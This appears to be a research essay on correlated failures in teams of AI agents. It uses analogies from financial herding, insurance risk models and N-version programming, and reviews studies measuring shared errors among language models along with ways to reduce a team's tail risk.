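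Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi's result requires three conditions. The banks must draw on a common pool of assets, because a bank can diversify over assets of its own without becoming more like its rival. Failure must cause an abrupt loss, as a bank run does. The customer must be unable to dictate how the banks invest. The two authors also describe a later model by Wagner in which investors fear having to sell at the same time as everyone else, so they hold different, less diversified portfolios. Agents that bear part of the loss from failing together can thus correct some of the problem without a planner.

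### Many insurers, few risk models

Agents can also end up alike because they judge risk with the same tool. In 1693 a French fleet attacked an Anglo-Dutch merchant convoy and caused losses of around £1 million. Much of London's young insurance trade had underestimated the danger and covered the same ships, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) uses this case to introduce a modern version of the problem.

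Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes usually buy their risk models from outside firms, and three vendors dominate the market. In surveys of Bermuda insurers, the share that relied on a single model rose from 39.4% in 2011 to 59.4% in 2017, while the share using models from all three vendors fell from 21.2% to zero. Heinrich and colleagues connect this kind of concentration to Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, which require certified models. The surveys can't establish that link, because Bermuda is outside the EU and the single-model share had already reached 48.5% in 2015, the year before the rules took effect.

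Their simulation follows insurers that collect premiums, hold capital, pay dividends and cover rare, very large losses. The insurers can pass on part of the risk through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. When the industry as a whole uses too few risk models, more firms default, more claims go unpaid and profits are lower. Reinsurance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. This makes sense if reinsurers have to pay many clients at once after an error the clients share.

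An insurer benefits from using several models because averaging their forecasts cancels some of their errors. The industry benefits when insurers use different models, because a mistake in one model then bankrupts only some firms. These two aims can conflict. If every insurer averages the same three models, each forecast improves, but all the insurers share whatever error remains, like the two agents with evenly split holdings. Heinrich and colleagues add that variety may be worth having even if one vendor's model is better than the rest. No single insurer would choose a worse model just to give the industry that variety.

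The simulation shows that shared models can cause joint failures in an industry that behaves plausibly. Heinrich and colleagues call it a first step towards an industry model that could test policies, and it does not estimate how likely a real collapse is. A team of agents built on one language model raises a similar concern, but how serious it is depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

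### A limit that makes everyone sell

Shared holdings do their damage without anyone reacting. When agents do react, they can turn a small loss into a large one.

Suppose a fund has assets of 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own (its equity). Its leverage is 100 / 10 = 10, the most it is allowed. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth 99 and its equity is 9, so its leverage rises to 11. To get back to 10, it has to sell assets worth 9, nine times its loss, and use the money to repay debt.

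Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, use this arithmetic to explain how falling prices can cause further falls. If sales push prices down, the seller's remaining assets lose value, its leverage rises again, and it has to sell more.

How far the selling goes depends on how many funds follow the same rule. Suppose that each time a fund sells 9, the price falls by a further 0.05%, and that the effect is proportional to the size of the sale. The table shows the result of an initial 1% fall after all selling has stopped.

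| Funds with the same asset and limit | Total fall in price | Loss per fund, out of equity of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 4.1 |
| 40 | 17.8% | 9.1 |

With 40 funds, the first round of sales lowers the price by 2%, twice the original fall. The next round lowers it by 3.6% and the one after by 5.2%. The selling dies down only because the funds have little left to sell. Without leverage limits, each fund would have lost 1.

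Shared hedging left the agents' total loss unchanged, but forced selling increases it. Forced selling also makes tests of individual funds misleading. Someone who tests a single fund against a 1% fall will record a loss of 1.05 and conclude that the limit works well. That figure is correct for a fund on its own, but the same fund among 40 would lose almost nine times as much.

A fund with some slack doesn't have to sell as soon as prices fall. If its equity is 12.5 instead of 10, its leverage starts at 8, and prices must fall by about 2.8% before it reaches the limit. But funds have a reason to use up that slack, because higher leverage raises returns in good times.

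Adrian and Shin found that in US data from 1963 to 2006, households' leverage fell when the value of their assets rose, as it does for anyone who keeps a house and a mortgage. But the leverage of securities firms, including the big Wall Street investment banks, rose as their assets grew and fell as their assets shrank. This implies larger purchases in booms and larger sales in downturns than in the example, where leverage stays constant. Changes in these firms' short-term borrowing also helped to predict changes in expected stock market volatility, which is consistent with the feedback but doesn't prove that the borrowing caused the volatility.

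### Risk that the system creates

A VaR limit can force even larger sales than a leverage limit. Suppose the fund must keep its VaR no higher than its equity, and its VaR is 10% of its assets. After the 1% fall, its equity is 9, so it may hold 90 of assets and must sell 9, as before. But a sudden fall also tends to raise estimates of risk. If VaR rises to 11% of assets, the fund may hold only 9 / 11% = 81.8 and must sell 17.2.

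Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, model a market whose traders are indifferent to risk but must obey a limit of this kind. The limit makes them act as if they were risk-averse, and more so as their capital runs out. Danielsson and colleagues call the resulting volatility endogenous risk because the system adds it to the risk from outside news.

Their results also show a benefit of the limits. When traders have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and make prices steadier than the news alone would. But when capital is low, they sell into falling markets, and volatility climbs far above its normal level. Unrelated assets begin to move together because the same traders are selling all of them. Long quiet periods can therefore precede rare, severe crises, and risk estimates based on those periods will be too low.

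The model excludes all other causes, and its parameters are illustrative and only roughly calibrated. It shows that prudent limits alone can produce a crisis pattern, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed to any real crisis. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001), an earlier simulation by the same researchers, compared markets with and without widespread VaR limits. Prices were lower and more volatile with the limits, and slumps were deeper and longer.

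Endogenous risk also arises outside finance. The Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge, opened on 10 June 2000 and began to sway violently almost at once. Danielsson and Shin (2002) explain why in *Endogenous Risk*. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and among thousands of walkers out of step these pushes cancel. But when a gust moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. That pushed the bridge further, which made everyone adjust again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the number of people on the bridge rose to 156, then sharply when ten more joined them.

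The chance of a thousand people walking in step is practically zero if each person steps independently, but close to certain once they all respond to the same movement. Danielsson and Shin name two conditions for this kind of risk: individuals react to their surroundings, and their actions affect those surroundings. Many teams of agents meet both, including delivery robots that reroute around congestion and software agents that retry a request when a shared server slows down.

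Danielsson and Shin's main financial example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits a fund's losses by selling shares as prices fall. Formal programmes covered about $100 billion, only around 3% of the market's value. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. Under their rules, the funds should have sold $12 billion of shares in response, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so a backlog remained when trading opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash. Portfolio insurance works only if a fund can always find buyers, which a fund could reasonably expect when selling alone but not when so many others were selling too.

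Some regulators have accepted this reasoning. British life insurers normally had to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks because insurers close to failing it might have had to sell shares while prices were falling.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the world's most successful hedge funds suffered record losses. Nearly all of them used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, which should have protected them from market-wide movements. The main stock indexes rose on 7 and 8 August, when the funds' heavy losses began.

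Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day, the strategy buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the winners. The second row of figures multiplies the returns by four, to match the borrowing Khandani and Lo thought typical of such funds.

| | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August | Whole week |
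|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra borrowing | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% | −0.43% |
| With typical borrowing | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% | −1.72% |

The weekly figures are sums of the daily returns, including a small gain on Monday. An investor who held on all week had an unremarkable result, but one who sold out on Thursday evening lost about a quarter of their money in three days and missed the recovery.

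Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had to sell its shares quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. By the evening of 8 August, many of those funds had either decided to cut their risk or exceeded limits set by their lenders. Cutting risk was "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". The funds all did it at once, which caused the losses of 9 August.

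The funds had similar holdings because they searched the same historical data for patterns and often bought the same commercial software for measuring risk. Because they chose investments in similar ways, their shared reaction was much more harmful.

A comparison with August 1998 supports this account. Russia's default that month forced many bond funds to sell, but the simulated share strategy showed no stress. By 2007 far more money was following such strategies, and their profits had shrunk. To match the average return of 1998, a fund in 2007 would have needed leverage of almost 9, up from 2 in 1998. More funds were therefore trading the same shares, with less room for losses.

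Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, returned to the question with records of individual share trades. They found signs that funds had begun selling in July and that market makers, who stand ready to buy when others want to sell, pulled back starting on 8 August. Pulling back was prudent too, but it meant each sale moved prices further.

The quick rebound is the best evidence for forced selling, since bad news about the companies would have lowered their share prices for longer. But all of this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, could not identify the first seller, and called their conclusions tentative in both papers. In 2007 they assumed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

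### Hurried patching in November 2026

Organisations face a similar choice when someone discovers a flaw in software they all use. In autumn 2026, AI tools helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and officials urged everyone to install fixes quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports that the hurry caused some limited outages and delays. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed an outage at the National Security Agency on 17 November to this patching, after which some systems did "not come back up".

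Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the disruptions were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. Only the outages that followed the PHP fixes illustrate a shared reaction, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe those as limited.

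The safer choice for each agent can still be worse for the group. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same software, and a new patch has a 1% chance of breaking every system that installs it. An organisation that waits for others to try the patch first has a 3% chance of a break-in, so each is safer if it patches immediately. If they all do, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. If they all wait and the break-ins are independent, about 30 will have one. If the harm from k failures is k^s, patching immediately is worse for the group when s is above about 1.3.

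That result depends on the break-ins being independent, which is doubtful. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they repair, so a published patch can help attackers find every organisation that hasn't installed it. If a single attack would hit all 1,000 together, waiting carries a 3% chance of a joint failure and patching immediately only 1%, so patching immediately is better for any s.

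## How often do AI agents fail at the same time?

A shared habit endangers a team only to the extent that it makes the members fail together, and researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents do. Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

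Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 in all were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. If every version had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of seeing even one such input in the whole experiment would have been about 1 in 5,000.

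Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without talking to each other. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later repeated part of the test on another problem and again found that the versions did not fail independently. Hatton also showed that several versions may still be more reliable than one.

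### Two formulas for shared errors

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two agents, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, with an error counted as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Then

P(both wrong) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both agents would fail at once if their errors were independent, and the second is what the overlap adds. The total can't exceed the smaller of the two agents' error rates.

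In the earlier example, two agents each fail in 4% of runs. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.16% of runs, but a correlation of 0.4 raises this to 1.7%. If each failure adds 10 to the team's loss, the correlation raises the team's CVaR at the 5% level from 10.32 to 13.4. If the team's loss is instead the square of the number of failures, its CVaR rises from about 1.1 to 2.0, which is more than the sum of the individual CVaRs, 1.6.

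The other formula converts a correlation into a number of independent votes. If N agents have the same error rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. This comes from comparing variances. If v is the variance of one agent's error, the average error of N independent agents has variance v/N, while correlation ρ multiplies that by 1 + (N − 1) × ρ. The formula gives the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of agents is worth more than 2.5 votes.

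In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges.

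Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so an "error" in this test can mean siding with a sizeable minority of people. The simulation accounts for this by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed, and difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall. But a sentence can be hard for models without being hard for people, so shared difficulty could still explain some of the other 93%.

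The phrase "worth two votes" describes how much the share of wrong judges varies from pair to pair, not how often all nine are wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on less than one. Two independent judges with the same 32% average error rate would both be wrong on about 105.

### Why pairs are not enough

Suppose each of three agents, A, B and C, fails half the time, and the failures of any two are independent. C's failures can still depend on A's and B's together in several ways.

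| When C fails | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B fails | 0% | 75% |
| Independently of A and B together | 12.5% | 50% |
| When both or neither of A and B fail | 25% | 25% |

In every row, each pair of agents has a correlation of zero and fails together 25% of the time. But if each failure adds 10 to the team's loss, the team's CVaR at the 5% level is 20 in the first row and 30 in the last. A team that relies on majority votes would still be safer in the last row, because the majority is wrong three times as often in the first.

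Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail. This matters more as a team grows. Suppose, for example, that all models get the same 5% of questions wrong, and that each errs independently on 15.8% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions, and the correlation between any two is only 0.21. Two models fail together on 7.4% of questions. Ten fail together on 5.0%, as would a thousand. If ten models erred independently at the same 20% rate, they would all fail together on about one in ten million questions.

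Chen counted such questions directly, using 67 models for mathematics, 18 for programming contests and 52 for graduate-level multiple-choice science. Chen also gave models some of the science questions without the answer options.

| Task | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Programming contests | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
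| Science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

In mathematics, the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of 2.1% to 2.3%, less than half the actual one. The science results look like the opposite because of the question format, as the last two rows show. When the same 79 questions came with answer options, at least one model got each of them right. Luck probably explains much of this difference, since 52 models guessing at random among four options would all miss only about once in three million questions. A lucky guess by one of 52 members makes a team no safer unless someone can tell which member guessed correctly.

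The counts are small, and the 95% interval for mathematics runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A faulty answer key or an overly strict grader can also make every model appear to fail the same question. Grading problems may account for some of the 17 questions, since the best model in the pool scored 83.6% in mathematics, while leading models were already scoring above 95% on that benchmark in 2025. Language models graded the written science answers, and if the graders shared a mistake, they could fail every model at once.

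### Agreeing on the wrong answer

When two agents are both wrong but give different answers, anyone who compares the answers can tell that at least one is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two wrong models give the same answer instead. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions (Helm) and one with 349 models and 12,032 questions (HuggingFace). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13% for random choice.

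When two models both got a question wrong, they agreed more often if they shared a developer or underlying design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features, so better models may not make teams safer by themselves. However, the figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, and better models produce fewer of those. Faulty answer keys may also contribute to the similarity, because two accurate models that both answer a mis-marked question correctly are counted as sharing an error.

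Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm's model ranks the applicants and the firm interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool, about 20% got none, so applying to 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection is necessarily a shared error.

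Shared wrong answers are especially bad for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote included some weak members, the weakest with an accuracy of 57.7%, but they do harm mainly because their errors overlap with those of the others. If the 15 voters had the same accuracies but made their errors independently, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time.

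All 15 models failed together on only five questions (1.6%), but the majority vote was wrong on 15.7%. The 1.6% rate sets the limit when one success is enough and a reliable test can identify it, as with code that can be run against tests. If the team acts on the majority's answer, the relevant rate is 15.7%. When Manrique and colleagues examined the five shared failures, they judged one question ambiguous, traced another failure to a contested legal doctrine, and found that a third question depended on a document the models never received. Some of the shared failures are therefore weak evidence about the models.

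### Do different model families fail separately?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different developers reduces shared errors. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with true and false claims from five datasets, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. Most of their results come from probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the model treats a claim as true.

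| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Shared errors, same family | Shared errors, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation fell with both types of probe, but the rate of shared errors barely changed and in one case rose. The first formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. They share an error on 9.8% of the claims if their correlation is 0.36, and on 8.2% if it is 0.26. If the correlation is 0.26 but the partner from the other family accepts 25% of false claims, the shared rate is 9.5%.

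Something like this happened in the study because two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, the accuracy gap vanished and the correlation still fell, but shared errors were 8.4% in both groups with logistic probes and fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the other probes. Shared errors for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a second model to check the first would learn more from measuring that pair's shared errors than from knowing who built the models.

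Variety can still be useful despite these averages. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It still outperformed every member. Kohli's panel, equivalent to 2.2 votes, did no better than its best judge, so the number of effective votes alone isn't enough to determine whether a panel is worth having.

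Running one model several times gives the least variety. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 copies. Copies that answer separately don't influence one another, but their errors are still correlated because some questions are harder than others. With pₖ for the chance that one copy gets question k right and p̄ for the average of these chances, the correlation is

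ρ = variance of pₖ across questions / (p̄ × (1 − p̄)).

If a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, ρ is 1 and extra copies add nothing. If it has a 50% chance of getting each question right, ρ is 0. The real models were close enough to the first case that voting helped little. On school mathematics, the chance that at least one of 30 copies was right was 54%, against 34% for a single copy, but voting achieved almost none of that gain. When the models made rough numerical estimates, errors common to all copies of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging the estimates cut the error by only about 6%. Most of the models had to answer before explaining themselves, which lowers accuracy, so these figures may not apply to models that reason first.

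### How much correlation can a vote tolerate?

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose making unreliable agents reliable by voting. Their system breaks a job into small steps, has several models carry out each step, and keeps the majority's answer. They aim for the Six Sigma standard from manufacturing, which is 3.4 errors per million. If each agent errs on 5% of steps, independently of the others, a majority vote among five agents is wrong 0.12% of the time, and a vote among 13 is wrong about once in a million steps.

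For correlated errors, Patel and colleagues give the bound

P(wrong majority) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p,

where p is one agent's error rate and P_ind is the rate of wrong majorities when errors are independent. From this they conclude that 11 agents with a 5% error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

Their own bound contradicts that. At a correlation ρ of 0.99, it gives an error rate of 4.95%, close to a single agent's. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives about 0.05%, some 150 times the target. Because of an algebra error, they present the smallest tolerable value of 1 − ρ as the largest tolerable ρ. Eleven agents miss the target even when their errors are independent, with an error rate of 5.8 per million. According to the bound, thirteen agents meet the target only if ρ is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families, for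 which the bound gives 0.4%, about 1,200 times the target.

A system may still meet the target when its bound is above it. The formula's proof assumes that the agents behave identically in a share ρ of cases and independently in the rest, so the bound can fail under other kinds of dependence. In the three-agent example, where every correlation is zero, the formula gives 50%, but the majority can be wrong 75% of the time.

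Patel and colleagues also report reaching 3.4 errors per million in three business uses. To show with 95% confidence that a system is that reliable, testers would need nearly 900,000 steps without an error. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Patel and colleagues concede that voting can't correct a bias all the agents share. Their design also assumes that agents rarely err in the same way, which fits poorly with the 87% in the legal test.

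### From answering questions to acting over time

The question tests show that separately built models share many errors, so multiplying their error rates badly underestimates how often they fail together. The tests are much weaker evidence about a team at work. In the tests, every model gets the same question at the same moment, whereas a team usually divides its work, and agents with different jobs have fewer chances to make the same mistake. The tests also count every error as equally bad.

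*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) studies more realistic decisions. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily advice to buy or sell 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. Zhang scored each call by the share price about a month later. On the 177 scored occasions when all three models made a call on the same stock, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

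Nearly all the joint calls were unanimous advice to buy, so the same price movement made all three models right or all three wrong. Agents that traded on this advice would have had nearly comonotonic losses, like the funds with similar holdings in August 2007. But the figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because it leaves out days when one of them made no call. Across all their calls, DeepSeek advised selling 27.5% of the time and Claude only 1.8%. The study also covers only one market over nine months, and its month-long scoring periods overlap, so the 177 calls amount to far fewer independent tests.

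Agents in a team also read one another's work, which can add errors that testing them separately doesn't reveal. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models use the same retrieved evidence to decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Combining their separate answers by vote gave the right result on 82.9% of questions, or 83.4% when votes were weighted by confidence, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. When each model could read the others' arguments and revise its answer, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota found that confidently wrong models had persuaded others to drop correct answers.

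Discussion doesn't always hurt. The copies in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study did much better at mathematics when they could revise their answers. The gain was the same with one teammate as with 29, and probably came mostly from having a second chance to think. A mathematical argument is also easier to check than a judgement about conflicting news reports. A correlation measured when agents answer separately doesn't predict what happens once they talk.

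The correlation between two agents' errors at a single step can differ from the correlation between their failures on a long task. Suppose two agents each carry out the same 100 steps, with a 1% chance at every step of making an error that ruins the task. Each agent then fails in 63% of runs. If their errors at each step have a correlation of 0.4 and the steps are otherwise independent, the correlation between their failures on the whole task is only 0.29, because the agents can fail at different steps. If an early mistake by one agent misleads the other, the correlation can be much higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič leave tasks in which every step must succeed for future work.

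The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare failures. If two agents each fail in 0.1% of runs, they would fail together once in a million runs if they were independent, and about 400 times as often if their failures had a correlation of 0.4. But researchers have measured correlations near 0.4 on questions that models often get wrong, and rare failures may have different causes, such as an outage at a provider that all the agents depend on. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measures dependence between judge models, warns that its correlations may not hold for larger or differently composed panels, and that its estimates for the strongest models rest on few errors. Correlations between agents that rarely fail are even harder to estimate because there are fewer failures to count.

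## What reduces the tail risk of a team?

Joint failures can happen often enough to matter but too rarely to measure, so designers have to act before the records are complete. Designers can search for joint failures before the team goes into use, give agents an incentive to avoid them, choose members that are more reliable or less alike, or limit the damage when one member fails.

### Testing the assembled team

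Two agents can each be safe on every possible input and still be dangerous together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this by constructing two series of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …. None of them calls a dangerous program when it runs alone, but αᵢ and βⱼ together call one if i = j. Testing each agent alone, however thoroughly, would not show which pairs to keep apart.

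Agents that each behave acceptably can also work badly together. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists conflict, deadlock, duplicated work and delay among the possible results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a shop that expects a surge in demand for old games consoles. One agent orders huge stocks, assuming prices will stay the same, while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles arrive just as customers lose interest.

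The same guide, written for organisations that control all of their agents, recommends testing in four stages:

1. simulation in simplified scenarios;
2. a sandbox with realistic constraints but no contact with the outside world;
3. a small pilot with extra human oversight;
4. full deployment with monitoring.

Each stage risks more harm than the one before, so a result that contradicts an earlier stage is a reason to stop and investigate. The pilot's extra oversight can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely. Published tests mostly stop at the second stage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine benchmarks for multi-agent safety, all of which use sandboxes and a restricted set of tools.

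Testers also need a comparison that isolates the effect of teamwork. Evaluations often lack one, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems. Li and colleagues describe a study with such a comparison, in which attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with a central coordinator.

If testers record every agent's loss in every run, they can also estimate how much of the team's CVaR comes from agents failing in the same runs. They keep agent A's losses in order, shuffle agent B's among the runs, and recalculate the team's CVaR. For two agents that each lose 10 in 4% of runs and always fail together, CVaR at the 5% level is 16 in the original record and about 10.32 after shuffling, so failing together accounts for about 5.68. The calculation doesn't show whether a shared component caused the joint failures or one agent disrupted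 the other.

The main drawback of testing combinations of faults is that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of agents, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out. If each of ten agents can work, stall or give a wrong answer, there are 59,049 combinations. Covering every pair of faults takes at most 180 tests but misses any danger that arises only when three faults occur at once. A tester who wants only the overall failure rate can instead run the team on typical jobs, but those runs will seldom include the rare combinations.

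### Making shared components fail on purpose

A stress test produces the rare event deliberately. Suppose ten agents each fail independently in 1% of runs, with a loss of 10 per failure, and all of them depend on a login service whose outages stop the whole team in 0.1% of runs. Team CVaR at the 1% level is 23.4, compared with 14.4 if the service never failed. More than a third of batches of 1,000 ordinary runs would contain no outage, but a tester who switches the service off sees the loss of 100 immediately.

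The test measures the size of the loss but not its frequency, which the tester has to find elsewhere, for example in the provider's records. Team CVaR depends on that frequency. If outages occur in 0.2% of runs instead of 0.1%, team CVaR is 32.4.

For exploring tail risks, Reid and colleagues prefer interventions of this kind to long simulations of normal conditions. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. That works badly for joint failures, because if none occur in the simulation, the estimated rate is zero whatever the factor. Applying the factor to the highest rate consistent with the runs would be better. For 1,000 runs without a joint failure, that rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

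Stress tests also miss any shared component that nobody thought to include. To find such components, Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether agents have the same base model, training data or prompts, and giving all of them the same unfamiliar cases. They also propose measuring how similar the agents' answers are, but warn that different wording can hide identical ideas. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that even choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared failures among groups that scored about the same on the paper's own diversity measure. Where the right answers are known, counting the cases that all the agents get wrong is a more direct measure.

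### Charging agents for team losses

An Euler charge, which is an agent's average loss in the team's worst runs, gives the agent a reason to avoid failing in the same runs as others. In the earlier example of two agents choosing between North and South, an agent's own CVaR is 8 on either route. Its Euler charge is 8 if both agents take the same route and 5.16 if they separate (with equally bad runs weighted equally), so an agent that shares a route with its partner gains by switching. If both switch at once, they meet again on the other route, so they should choose in turn.

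The evidence for this measure is mostly mathematical. The bank data on marginal expected shortfall suggest that losses on the system's bad days are worth measuring, but they don't show that charging banks for those losses would have changed their behavior.

Charging also requires working out which agent caused which loss. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, note that logs may be incomplete or hard to interpret, and that better record-keeping helps with both problems. It doesn't help when harm arises from many actions that were each reasonable. No single step is decisive in that case, and they conclude that the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. A formula will still divide such a loss, but some agents may be charged for harm they could not have prevented.

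### More different members or more reliable ones?

The argument for requiring agents to differ is that agents with different weaknesses can cover for one another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a recent repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, only partly supports this. Five AI coding systems, running 23 models between them, were asked to write the missile-launch program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test and went on to the million-input trial.

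At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs from different coding systems in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs failed because they calculated the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification given to every coding system.

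Majority voting still helped. Over all possible groups of three programs, the vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed on 419 inputs and the worst program on 10,469. But that one program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged 173. Discarding it would therefore have achieved most of the reduction in average failures that voting did. Any of the 27 programs that never failed would have beaten the average group of three.

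To benefit from this, a designer has to know which programs are good. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing the entry test's 200 random cases, but only a 5% chance of passing 7,150. The longer test is easy to run if a trusted reference supplies the right answers, as one did in this experiment. Where no reference exists, comparing programs written differently may be one of the few ways to notice an error.

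The formula for shared errors shows how the two approaches compare. Suppose two copies of an agent each fail in 4% of runs, their failures have a correlation of 0.6, and each failure causes a loss of 10. The designer can either replace one copy with a different but weaker agent or improve both copies.

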